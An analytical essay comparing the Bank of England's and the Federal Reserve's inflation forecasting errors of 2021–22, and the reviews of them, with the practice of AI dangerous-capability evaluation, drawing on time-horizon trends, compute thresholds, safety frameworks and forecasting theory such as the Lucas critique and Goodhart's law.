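# Lessons for AI risk monitoring from central bank forecasting failures

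## What do central banks forecast, and what do AI risk monitors watch?

A central bank sets a country's short-term interest rate. Most central banks in rich countries set it to meet an inflation target, usually 2% a year. Interest rates affect inflation slowly, so these banks rely heavily on forecasts. In 2021 and 2022 those forecasts were badly wrong. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts that peak more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts of mid-2021. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), also forecast too little inflation. Central banks had also failed to foresee the financial crisis of 2008, and after both episodes they published unusually detailed accounts of what had gone wrong.

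AI risk monitoring is much younger than central bank forecasting but has a similar purpose. Companies, governments and independent groups test AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to notice those abilities early enough to put safeguards in place. The people who do this have few forecasting failures of their own to study, while central bankers have many.

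### Why a central bank has to forecast

When the Bank of England raises Bank Rate, its policy rate, financial markets react quickly. Mortgages become more expensive and the pound tends to rise. Spending takes longer to respond, and prices move slowly because firms change them, and the wages they pay, only occasionally. Burr and Willems (2024), in *About a rate of (general) interest*, report that before the pandemic only about a fifth of UK prices changed each month, and that employers typically reset wages once a year.

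Burr and Willems estimate that between 1997 and 2019 an unexpected rise of one percentage point in Bank Rate lowered the price level by 0.3%, with the largest effect after about a year. The effect on unemployment peaked after a year and a half, and the effect on GDP after two years. Central bankers more often quote a lag of 18 to 24 months for the effect on inflation, a figure that Mann (2023), in *Expectations, lags, and the transmission of monetary policy*, describes as a sort of folk wisdom. There is no strong reason to expect the two figures to agree, since the lag varies with the state of the economy. On either figure, a rate rise does little about current inflation, so the bank has to act on the inflation it expects.

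In November 2026, for example, the Bank of England raised Bank Rate to 4%. Inflation had reached 3.5% in September, largely because a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projected about 5% by the middle of 2027. The rate-setters saw only limited evidence that higher energy prices were spreading into other prices and wages, but they judged that enough inflationary pressure was "in the pipeline" to justify the rise. They voted for it by eight to one, and the dissenter wanted a bigger rise.

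### How staff build a forecast

Official statistics arrive late, and statisticians keep revising many of them for years, so central banks first have to estimate the current state of the economy. When the Bank of England publishes a forecast, its latest full quarterly data are from two quarters earlier. Staff fill the gap with short-term statistical models, which extrapolate from monthly figures and business surveys and contain little economic theory. For inflation, they forecast the prices of different goods and services separately and then combine them. The rest of the forecast starts from these estimates.

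Recent patterns are less useful for forecasting two or three years ahead. For that, Bank of England staff use COMPASS, a structural model whose equations are meant to describe how households, firms and other economic actors behave. In a review that the Bank commissioned, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, former Fed chair Ben Bernanke (2024) found that COMPASS had come to serve mainly as a framework for combining the results of other models with human judgement. The Bank has since updated COMPASS and still treats it as the core of the forecast.

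The part of such models that matters most for inflation is the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and spare capacity in the economy. When few people are out of work, employers bid up wages and firms raise prices, and when many are, the pressure eases. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, give the version that summarised the Fed staff's view on the eve of the pandemic:

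πₜ = απₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)π*ₜ₋₁ + β(Uₜ − U*ₜ) + Zₜ + εₜ

Here πₜ is core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices. It depends partly on its own recent value, πₜ₋₁, and partly on a long-run trend, π*, with the balance set by α, a number between 0 and 1. U is the unemployment rate, and U* is the rate the economy can sustain without extra pressure on prices. The coefficient β is negative, so unemployment below U* pushes inflation up. Z is changes in import and energy prices, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

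Suppose α in this equation is 0.5 and a one-off jump in import prices adds one percentage point to inflation. If nothing else changes, the jump still adds half a point in the next period and a quarter of a point in the one after, and its effect keeps shrinking from there. Inflation drifts back to trend unless new shocks arrive, unemployment stays away from U*, or the trend moves. Before the pandemic, the Fed staff assumed that the trend was stable and β was small, and both assumptions had fitted the data since the mid-1990s. But as Peneva and her co-authors admit, the staff did not fully understand why the assumptions fitted, so it was hard to tell when they might stop fitting.

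Forecasters also need values for things that their model does not explain. They take the paths of these variables as given, and call them conditioning assumptions. The Bank of England takes future interest rates and energy prices from financial markets, and taxes and public spending from announced government policy. For the November 2026 forecast, staff averaged energy futures prices over the 15 working days to 27 October, when Brent crude oil averaged $108 a barrel. The published forecast may differ from what the rate-setters expect, because it uses market prices and rates even when they think the market is wrong about oil or about their own next move.

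Wrong assumptions can make a forecast inaccurate even when the model is sound. Inflation in September 2026 was 0.4 percentage points above the projection the Bank had published in July, mainly because motor fuel prices rose when the projection had assumed they would fall. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so this one was +0.4 percentage points. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

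People then adjust the result. In the period Bernanke reviewed, the Bank's rate-setters had come to believe that past inflation was affecting wages more strongly, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the forecast. Staff generally add each round's adjustments to those of earlier rounds, so a forecast can reflect many old decisions.

The result is the baseline, or central forecast. A central bank may also work out scenarios, which are alternative paths under different assumptions. The November 2026 report has two, one in which energy prices jump again and stay high and one in which demand weakens. Central banks usually put far less work into scenarios than into the baseline. Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026), in *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, found 1,265 scenarios in the Fed's published records. They describe the typical one as the product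 of a single model plus some judgement, whereas a large team worked on each baseline. The scenarios illustrated particular risks without indicating how likely those risks were.

### Who drafts and who decides

Bank of England staff draft the forecast, and the nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets the interest rate. Five members are senior Bank officials, including the Governor, and the finance minister appoints the other four from outside the Bank. Bernanke followed the November 2023 forecast round, which took about five weeks. Staff began by updating the previous forecast, the MPC joined them in the second or third week to question it, and the members approved a final version shortly before they voted. The forecast was then the Committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority of members need only agree that it is a reasonable baseline.

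At the Fed, by contrast, staff at the Board of Governors in Washington prepare a forecast before every meeting of the rate-setting Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), but the Committee never adopts it as its own. The forecast goes into a briefing book called the Tealbook, and the public sees the projections only after five years, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*. Nineteen people take part in FOMC meetings, twelve of whom vote, and once a quarter the Fed publishes the participants' separate projections. Bernanke (2025), in *Improving Fed communications*, recalls that the Committee tried in 2012 to agree on a collective forecast and gave up, largely because it was too big and too dispersed to settle one in a two-day meeting. Participants do not publish the assumptions behind their numbers, and taking part is evidently optional, since Saphir (2026),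 in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reports that the Fed's own chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted no projection for interest rates in June 2026.

So "the Fed's forecast" can mean the staff's or the participants'. When the Fed gets inflation wrong, it is worth asking whose forecast missed.

### What AI risk monitors measure

The closest equivalent to economic data in AI monitoring is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, including harmful things. Testers might ask a model to find the fault in a laboratory procedure, break into a simulated computer network or carry out a piece of AI research unaided. To learn what the model could do for a determined user, they give it tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes use a version that developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Every result therefore has its own conditioning assumptions,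 such as the time and tools allowed, and a model that fails in ten minutes without tools may succeed if given a day and a code editor.

Monitors also follow trends across models. METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which of those tasks a model can complete. Longer tasks are generally harder, and a simple curve describes the fall in success:

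p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

In this formula, p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon", h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model has a 20% chance on a task that takes a person 32 hours. Plotting h against the release dates of successive models gives a trend that forecasters can extend. This method resembles a central bank's short-term statistical models in that it extrapolates a trend without a theory of why it should continue.

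Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a cruder measure, but developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. One weakness of this measure is that training methods keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

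Incident reports record harm or near misses that occur after people have started using a model. In that respect they are more like inflation figures than forecasts, although they depend on somebody noticing the incident and choosing to report it.

AI monitoring has no agreed structural model, comparable to the Phillips curve, for estimating expected harm from a test score. Experts use judgement instead, helped by occasional experiments that compare people working on a task with and without a model's assistance.

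### Who tests the models, and what a result sets off

AI developers do much of the testing of their own models, usually before release, and may also decide what the results mean. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models too, as do independent groups like METR, but they generally depend on the developer for access. By contrast, the Office for National Statistics, rather than the Bank of England, compiles the inflation figures that show whether the Bank has met its target.

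A result matters most when it bears on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Large developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. Developers sometimes apply stronger protections before establishing that a model requires them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

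Thresholds are of little use if a model can cross one between tests. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, therefore aimed to test models again with every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). This was meant to secure lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. Central banks need a year or more of lead time because changes in interest rates take that long to have their full effect on inflation. An AI developer needs enough time to build the safeguards, which might be weeks for a better chatbot filter and much longer for protecting a model against theft by a foreign intelligence service.

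The law relies mostly on compute to determine which developers have duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model above would fall under the first law but not the second. Under both laws, developers mostly decide for themselves which abilities are too dangerous.

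### Acting on what nobody can observe

Rate-setters have to forecast next year's inflation, and they also have to estimate some of the present-day quantities in their equations. No statistical office measures U* or π*, so economists infer them from past data. *The Fed's Five Task Forces*, a Money and Banking commentary on the reviews that Warsh launched in June 2026, gives an example of how wrong such estimates can be. From 2002 to 2014, every real-time estimate of the gap between actual and potential US output showed more slack than economists now think existed, by 1.5 percentage points on average.

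AI monitors have the same difficulty. They want to know what a model could do in the hands of a capable and malicious user, possibly with tools that do not exist yet, but a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. In both fields, somebody has to act on an estimate before the harm is visible, and false alarms also do damage. An unnecessary rate rise puts people out of work, and an unnecessary safeguard can delay or degrade a useful product.

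The central bank reviews do not discuss monitoring dangerous AI, and this literature mentions AI for other reasons. In his 2024 review, Bernanke expects AI to become a forecasting tool. Herbst and his co-authors used a language model to help sort their scenarios, and *The Fed's Five Task Forces* treats AI as a force that will make estimates of slack even less reliable. Every lesson for AI monitoring is therefore inferred from another field, and some of these inferences will be weak.

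AI risk warnings can be harder to check than inflation forecasts, which weakens the comparison. The Bank of England can compare its forecasts with a new inflation figure every month. But if an AI developer adds safeguards after a warning and nothing bad happens, we can't tell from that outcome whether the warning was right.

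## How wrong were the forecasts of 2021 and 2022, and what did the reviews blame?

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and fall back to about 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation instead reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022 and did not return to the forecast path until the middle of 2024. At its worst, the forecast was 8.2 percentage points too low.

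In March 2021, Fed staff forecast that core inflation would be 2.2% that year and about 2% in the next two. Core inflation was actually about 4.5% in 2021 and 4.7% in 2022. The Fed's policymakers did no better. In December 2020, the median FOMC participant projected 1.8% for 2021 and 1.9% for 2022, according to *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic* (Gourio and Sarma, 2025).

A single forecast can be unlucky, so Bank of England staff also calculated a typical error over several years, the root mean squared error:

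RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Each e is one forecast error. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out, and it gives big errors extra weight. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 points have a simple average of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.6.

On this measure, the Bank of England found that its typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. Two years ahead, the error rose from 0.6 to 4.9 points. Errors in forecasting wage growth one year ahead more than tripled, from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The accuracy of unemployment forecasts barely changed at one year and improved at longer horizons, so it was mostly the wage and price forecasts that got worse.

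### Rerunning the August 2021 forecast

The Bank's August 2021 forecast used energy prices taken from financial markets, and its gas price for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below the actual price. To estimate how much this contributed to the error in the inflation forecast, Bank staff replaced the assumed energy prices with the actual ones and put the forecast through a model of the economy. The resulting rise in forecast inflation is energy's share of the error. It includes indirect effects, such as a bakery charging more because its ovens cost more to run.

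Energy accounted for about 4 of the 8.2 points. In *Learning from forecast errors*, a technical paper published with the evaluation, staff also replaced the model's other conditioning assumptions with the true values, including those for interest rates, government spending, the exchange rate and world prices. Together, these corrections explained 5.7 points. Energy contributed 3.9, wider global prices 1.9 and a weaker pound 0.4. Those three add up to more than 5.7 because other surprises pushed inflation down. For example, markets had expected Bank Rate to rise by 0.45 percentage points, but the MPC raised it by 5.15.

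Roughly 70% of the peak error seems to come from wrong inputs. That figure probably makes the Bank's 2021 models look better than they were, because staff ran the exercise on the latest version of COMPASS. *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model*, by Albuquerque, Chan and colleagues, describes that version, which includes imported energy in both production and consumption. The Bank improved its treatment of energy partly because of what happened in 2021 and 2022. The counterfactual therefore estimates what the newer model would have forecast with the right prices, whereas staff in August 2021 would have had to use the older models even if they had known the future gas price.

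World export prices illustrate how much the choice of model can matter. In the models of 2021, the unexpected rise in those prices explained almost 1 point of the peak error. After examining the actual prices of goods in British shops, staff concluded that the rise had probably added another 2 points. Firms had passed on their costs faster and more fully than the models assumed. The Bank lists all of this under "other global factors", but the extra 2 points look more like an error in how the models related export prices to shop prices than an error in the inputs.

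The MPC raised interest rates because inflation was rising, so the higher path of Bank Rate was partly a result of the other surprises, although the counterfactual treats it as a separate surprise. A different model, or a different view of why each input changed, would split the 8.2 points differently.

### Why did inflation stay high?

Energy prices are a much poorer explanation for what happened after the peak. Two years after each forecast made from August 2021 onwards, inflation was on average nearly 2 points higher than the Bank had expected, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Staff corrected the conditioning assumptions in these forecasts too, this time using the models in use when each forecast was made, but the corrections explained little of the error. Energy prices had fallen faster than the forecasts of late 2021 and 2022 assumed, which should have left inflation below forecast.

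The Bank's main explanation is "second-round effects". After prices rose, workers expected further rises and won higher pay, and firms raised prices again to cover it. A UK version of a model by Bernanke and the economist Olivier Blanchard suggests that these effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The Bank also thinks wage-setting may have changed more permanently, for example because workers became less willing to accept a fall in real pay.

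There is some direct evidence that the Bank had set the link from wages to prices too weak. The test looks at whether the Bank's own wage forecasts could have predicted its inflation errors:

eₜ₊ₕ = a + b·wₜ + uₜ₊ₕ

Here w is the wage growth the Bank forecast at date t, e is the error in its inflation forecast for h quarters later, and u is the residual. If the Bank made proper use of its wage forecasts when forecasting inflation, b should be about zero. If b is positive, inflation tended to come in above forecast when the Bank expected strong wage growth, which suggests that the Bank allowed too little for the effect of wages on prices. Staff then adjust b for systematic errors in the wage forecasts.

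Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, applied this approach to the MPC's forecasts since 2011 and found that they tended to underestimate the effect of real wage growth on inflation, and that their Phillips curve was too flat. The Bank treats these results as only indicative. They depend on which years and outliers the researchers include, and a test with two variables can pick up the influence of a third. The evidence on wages therefore supports little more than the conclusion that the forecasts' link from wages to inflation was probably too weak. The same method suggests that the Bank also underestimated how strongly and quickly higher interest rates reduce inflation, which would have made its inflation forecasts too high.

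### The Fed's model with the right inputs

In a cleaner test, Peneva and colleagues on the Fed staff estimated a Phillips curve of the kind set out in the previous section, using data from 1988 to 2019. They then ran the model from early 2020 with the actual paths of import prices, energy prices and the gap between unemployment and its sustainable rate, so errors in forecasting those inputs could not affect the result. The model predicted only a small part of the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022.

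The reason is clear if β is small. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5 and β is −0.1. If unemployment stays one point below U* forever, inflation rises by 0.1 points at first and by 0.2 points in the end. With a relation that flat, a tight labour market can't add 2 or 3 points to inflation.

The staff made some input errors. They expected import and energy prices to rise less than they did. They were roughly right about the fall in unemployment, but U* seems to have risen faster than they thought, which left less slack. Correcting these errors made little difference. Most of the miss was specification error, which Peneva and her co-authors define broadly to include relations that had changed and causes that the equation left out, such as port and factory closures.

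One possible explanation was that the unemployment gap understated the demand for workers. Once nearly everyone who wants a job has one, extra demand may raise vacancies more than it lowers unemployment. In 2021 and 2022, US employers had an extraordinary number of vacancies for each unemployed person. But when the staff used this ratio in place of the unemployment gap, the model's inflation prediction rose by only 0.15 percentage points for 2021 and 0.45 for 2022, while the March 2021 forecast had missed by more than 2 points in each year. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the two measures had moved closely together before the pandemic, so the older data provide little evidence about which one matters.

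Several other explanations remain. Shortages may have let firms raise their prices by more than their costs rose. The Phillips curve may have become steeper once the economy ran out of spare capacity. The recovery's speed may itself have raised inflation, because producers of goods such as steel and cars could not expand fast enough. The staff say they can't yet work out how much each of these contributed, and it is hard to see how they could with only one such episode to study.

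Outside research hasn't settled the question either. Hajdini, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Inflation Since the Pandemic*, report a breakdown that sorts each spending category by whether its price and quantity moved unexpectedly in the same direction, which suggests a change in demand, or in opposite directions, which suggests a change in supply. By this method, supply added 3.2 percentage points to US inflation at its peak and demand added 3.1. Other methods give quite different answers. One study estimates that government support added 0.3 points to inflation, and another estimates 3 points.

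I don't think any of this means the Fed should have abandoned the equation. In July 2022 the staff forecast that overall inflation would fall by 4.9 points from its peak by the end of 2024, while unemployment rose by only 0.8 points. Inflation fell by about 4.5 points and unemployment rose by 0.5. The staff's framework assumed that the long-run trend would stay fairly stable, and this assumption held up well.

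The two reviews seem to disagree about what went wrong. The Bank's review attributes the errors at the peak mainly to the model's inputs, and the Fed's attributes them mainly to the relations between economic variables. Part of the difference is real, because the gas shock hit Britain much harder than America, but part comes from how the tests were done. The Bank was explaining overall inflation, which includes household energy bills, while the Fed staff were explaining core inflation, which excludes them. The Bank also used a model it had improved after the event, while the Fed staff used one estimated on pre-pandemic data. The Fed's is the better test of whether the old relations were at fault.

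### Did anyone else do better?

The usual defence of both banks is that other forecasters missed the inflation too. Bernanke compared the Bank of England with other central banks and with the average of a large panel of outside forecasters. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) of inflation forecasts made one year ahead, in percentage points. The panel forecast UK inflation, and each central bank forecast its own country's.

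| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters (UK) | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sveriges Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

The Bank's 4.60 is higher than the 3.7 given earlier because Bernanke's second period is shorter and covers more of the surge. Countries faced different shocks, so Canada's lower figure doesn't prove that its forecasters were better.

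Statistical models did not beat the Bank either. Bank staff tested a simple one that predicts inflation only from past inflation, using the figures available when each forecast was made. Over 2015–25, its typical error one year ahead was about 1.2 times the Bank's, and that of a larger model with 20 variables was 1.1 times. Two and three years ahead, both models matched the Bank's accuracy. The new version of COMPASS, without human judgement added, did slightly better than the Bank at those longer horizons, but it benefited from later improvements. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

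Forecasts in the United States also became less accurate. Gourio and Sarma found that FOMC participants' average error in projecting the following year's core inflation rose from 0.28 percentage points before the pandemic to 1.39 points in projections made between mid-2020 and the end of 2023. The average errors in two surveys of professional forecasters were 1.46 and 1.54 points in the later period. FOMC participants may have been slightly more accurate only because they made their projections a few weeks later, with more data.

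This is good evidence that the two banks were not unusually bad at forecasting, but much weaker evidence that the errors were unavoidable, because the forecasters were not independent. The Bank of England's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the outside panel. All the forecasters could see the same gas futures and the same two decades of quiet inflation data, and many used similar economic theory. Bernanke says that any deficiencies in method were common to central banks. The Bank's report attributes much of the deterioration to a more volatile economy, on the grounds that rival forecasts got worse too. But rival forecasts would also have got worse if they had the same weaknesses as the Bank's.

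Households were an exception. Gourio and Sarma compared professional forecasts of US consumer price inflation with the University of Michigan's survey of ordinary people. Before the pandemic, households had an average error of 1.22 percentage points, against 0.70 for professionals. In forecasts made from April 2020 to the end of 2023, households did better, with an average error of 2.18 points against 2.57. Households nearly always expect too much inflation, so they may just have been lucky that it rose. Gourio and Sarma checked this by subtracting each group's average pre-pandemic error, and households still did better, at 2.48 against 3.01. Household expectations had also started rising in early 2020, when those of professionals were falling. This is only one episode, but professionals could see these surveys at the time and might have given them more weight.

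The economists David Hendry and John Muellbauer make a stronger case against the defence in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*. They argue that the 1970s, with their war, energy crisis and high inflation, were a relevant precedent, and that the Bank refused to test its model on them. They point to a model of UK wages and prices that uses about 150 years of data and captures the 2022 surge well. That model then overpredicted inflation for 2023, partly because it assumed that wages would make up 80% of the previous year's inflation when they made up only 60%.

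Hendry helped develop that model. Its results for 2022 appeared in 2023, so it was not available as a rival forecast in August 2021. But the research on wages and prices behind it dates from 2009, and the Bank already had the data from the 1970s. Nobody could reasonably have expected the Bank to forecast the invasion of Ukraine, but it could have had a better idea of what a large energy shock would do to wages.

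### What can AI monitors do with a miss?

AI monitors could run the same kind of test on their own forecasts. In the previous section's example, a model with a time horizon of 8 hours had a 20% chance of succeeding at a 32-hour task. Suppose both figures were forecasts, and the model turns out to have a 16-hour horizon and to succeed at the 32-hour task 50% of the time. The forecast success rate was then 30 percentage points too low. Putting 16 hours into the original formula gives 33%, so the wrong horizon explains 13 points of the error and leaves 17 unexplained.

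Those 17 points could mean that the relation is wrong, perhaps because the forecasters fitted the curve to software tasks and this task is about planning a laboratory experiment. They could also come from an event the forecast had no way to include, such as another company releasing a free tool that does half the job. One result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If later models beat the corrected prediction by a similar amount on similar tasks, an error in the relation becomes the more likely explanation.

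Different causes of forecast error need different repairs. Wrong inputs call for better or more frequently updated assumptions, and for forecasts that cover a range of them. A wrong relation between variables needs new measurements and perhaps a new model, and updating the inputs every week won't fix it. The Fed staff could have known every import price in advance and still have missed most of the inflation. For events that nobody could have foreseen, the best preparation is a wider safety margin and the ability to respond quickly.

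"Nobody could have foreseen it" is also a convenient excuse, so monitors should check it against what people knew at the time. It is a fair description of the invasion of Ukraine, but the Bank says in one passage that gas prices rose by over 600% in the year to January 2022, before the invasion. A clearer case of a foreseeable event is the extension of the UK's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic. The Bank's February 2021 forecast assumed that the scheme would end on schedule, because that was announced government policy. Bernanke notes that people widely expected an extension, which the government announced soon afterwards, and unemployment came in well below the forecast. AI forecasters would make the same kind of mistake if they assumed that users will have only today's tools in a year's time.

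Agreement between AI monitors can also be falsely reassuring. If three groups test a model with similar tasks and the same tools, they may all underestimate it for the same reason.

To work out why a forecast was wrong, monitors have to keep the original forecast, its assumptions and the exact method that produced it. They should rerun the old method before trying an improved one, or they will end up, like the Bank, with a figure that mixes the two. Monitors have one advantage over economists, who cannot rerun the British economy of 2021 with different gas prices. A developer that has kept an old AI model can test it again with better tools and more time, and see directly whether the first testers missed something. Retesting can check forecasts of test results, but not forecasts of real-world harm.

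## Why do forecasting relations break, and can AI indicators break the same way?

When the Fed staff reran their inflation model with the right inputs, most of the error remained. The relations in the model were wrong or incomplete, although they had fitted the data for about 25 years. Economists have studied such failures since the 1970s and usually blame one of three causes: people change their behaviour when policy changes, a measure loses its meaning once somebody uses it as a target, or a trend or long-run average moves for outside reasons. All three can affect AI indicators, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

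### When people respond to policy

The economist Robert Lucas described the first problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). At the time, government economists used large statistical models to compare policies. They estimated the equations on past data, then changed the tax rate or level of public spending to see what the model predicted. Lucas objected that the equations summarised decisions people had made under the old policy. Suppose past tax cuts were temporary, and households saved most of the money. A model estimated on those years will show that tax cuts raise household spending only a little. If the government then makes a permanent cut, households can count on the money every year, and they will probably spend far more of it than the model predicts.

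In symbols, the modellers assumed that

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy variables, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data. Lucas argued that θ depends on the rule the government follows in setting x. If the rule changes, so does θ, and the old estimates no longer apply.

The Phillips curve shows how costly this can be. Suppose inflation (π) depends on expected inflation (πᵉ) and unemployment (U), all in per cent:

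π = πᵉ − 0.5(U − 5)

Inflation stays close to 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%. A statistician studying those years finds that π = 4.5 − 0.5U, where π is inflation and U is unemployment, both in percent. The statistician can't see from the data that expectations matter, because they never moved. The government then decides to hold unemployment at 3%. The equation predicts that inflation will stay at 3% permanently. But people may come to expect whatever inflation was the year before.

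| Year | Unemployment | Inflation if people always expect 2% | Inflation if people expect last year's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% | 5% |

The outcomes are identical in the first year, so a government watching for trouble would see none until the second year. Bringing inflation back down is also much harder if expectations have moved. If people always expect 2%, inflation returns to 2% as soon as unemployment returns to 5%. If they expect last year's rate, inflation stays at 5%, and getting it back to 2% takes, for example, two years of 8% unemployment.

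Lucas objected to using these models to compare policies. He accepted that they could forecast well in the short run, especially when forecasters kept adjusting them. Many economists responded by building models on things they did not expect policy to change, such as people's preferences and firms' technology. COMPASS, the Bank of England's main model, is one of these.

In their Economics Observatory article, Hendry and Muellbauer recommend testing instead. Economists can check whether the model's other equations shifted when policy changed in the past. Hendry and Muellbauer consider this fairly easy, and they call a scenario "worse than useless" if its model would shift once the policy took effect. The statistician in the example could not have run this test, because it needs past policy changes and he or she had only quiet years.

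### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities rely on them for control. The Bank had hoped to steer the economy using relations between the money supply, incomes and interest rates that had looked stable in the 1960s.

At various times between 1973 and 1980, for example, the Bank of England penalised British banks if their interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The banks responded by arranging some credit off their balance sheets. Measured money grew more slowly, but some of the borrowing had only moved to where the measure didn't count it. When the penalty ended in 1980, much of that business returned to the balance sheets and measured money jumped.

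Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique overlap, since the banks were responding to a policy. But in the Phillips curve example, the inflation and unemployment figures remain accurate and only the relation between them changes, whereas in the banking example the measure itself stopped being a good guide to credit.

Successful control can also make a good measure look useless. Suppose people always expect 2% inflation, and a rise in import prices adds 1 point to it. The central bank lets unemployment rise from 5% to 7%, which cancels the increase. If it does this every time, unemployment will vary while inflation stays at 2%, and a statistician may conclude that unemployment has no effect on inflation. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro made this argument in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019), and this effect may be one reason the Phillips curve looked so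 flat before the pandemic. The same could happen in AI monitoring. If developers add safeguards whenever a model scores high on a dangerous-capability test, high scores may show no relation to later harm even if the test is good.

### When an average moves

Michael Clements and David Hendry spent much of the 1990s classifying forecast errors by their source. They concluded that the most damaging source is usually a shift in an average. A simple forecasting model shows why:

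xₜ = μ + ρ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

Here x might be productivity growth, μ its long-run average and ρ the share of any gap from the average that remains the next year. Suppose μ is 2%, ρ is 0.5, and productivity growth falls permanently to 0.5%. The model treats the fall as temporary and forecasts growth of 1.25% for the following year and 1.95% for five years ahead. When growth is 0.5% again the next year, the model makes the same forecasts, and it will keep predicting a recovery until somebody changes μ.

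Suppose instead that ρ changes from 0.5 to 0.8 and the average stays at 2%. The forecasts get worse, but they are too low when growth has been above average and too high when it has been below, so the errors tend to cancel out. In the Phillips curve example, the effect of unemployment stayed at −0.5, and the forecast failed because expected inflation, which the statistician had treated as a constant, started to move. A change in behaviour damages forecasts most when it moves an average in this way.

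For about a decade, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its old rate, but it didn't. Hendry and Muellbauer report that a more robust version of a model like the forecaster's would have cut the typical error (RMSE) by 75% over the decade from early 2010.

Forecasters can make such a model more robust in two simple ways. One is to add the latest error to the next forecast. In the example, the model forecast 1.25% and growth was 0.5%, an error of −0.75 points, so the next forecast becomes 0.5%, which is right. The other is to forecast that growth will stay at its latest value instead of returning to the average. They can smooth either method by averaging over several recent periods.

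These methods help forecasts recover after a break but don't predict the break itself. They are also a poor choice if there was no break, because after one bad year they predict another. If growth varies randomly around a stable average, forecasting with last year's figure makes the typical error about 41% larger than forecasting with the average. So the forecaster still has to judge, usually with very little data, whether the latest surprise is a passing shock or a lasting shift.

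Hendry and Muellbauer think that structural models such as COMPASS are especially vulnerable to shifts in averages, because the mathematics behind them assumes that the averages on which people base their expectations still hold. When those averages move, the equations shift too. If they are right, the models that economists built to answer Lucas have a different serious weakness. Their criticism is harder to apply to the Bank's published forecasts, since staff and policymakers adjusted the model's results by hand.

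### Which cause fits 2021?

Goodhart's law is a poor explanation for the inflation of 2021. Central banks had targeted inflation for decades, but the price index still measured prices, and households really were paying more.

Policy did change some relations during the pandemic. In Britain, lockdowns caused annual GDP growth to swing from −28% to +25%, while the furlough scheme kept unemployment almost flat. A model estimated on earlier recessions would have predicted mass unemployment. This is close to what Lucas described, but it explains errors in unemployment forecasts better than errors in inflation forecasts.

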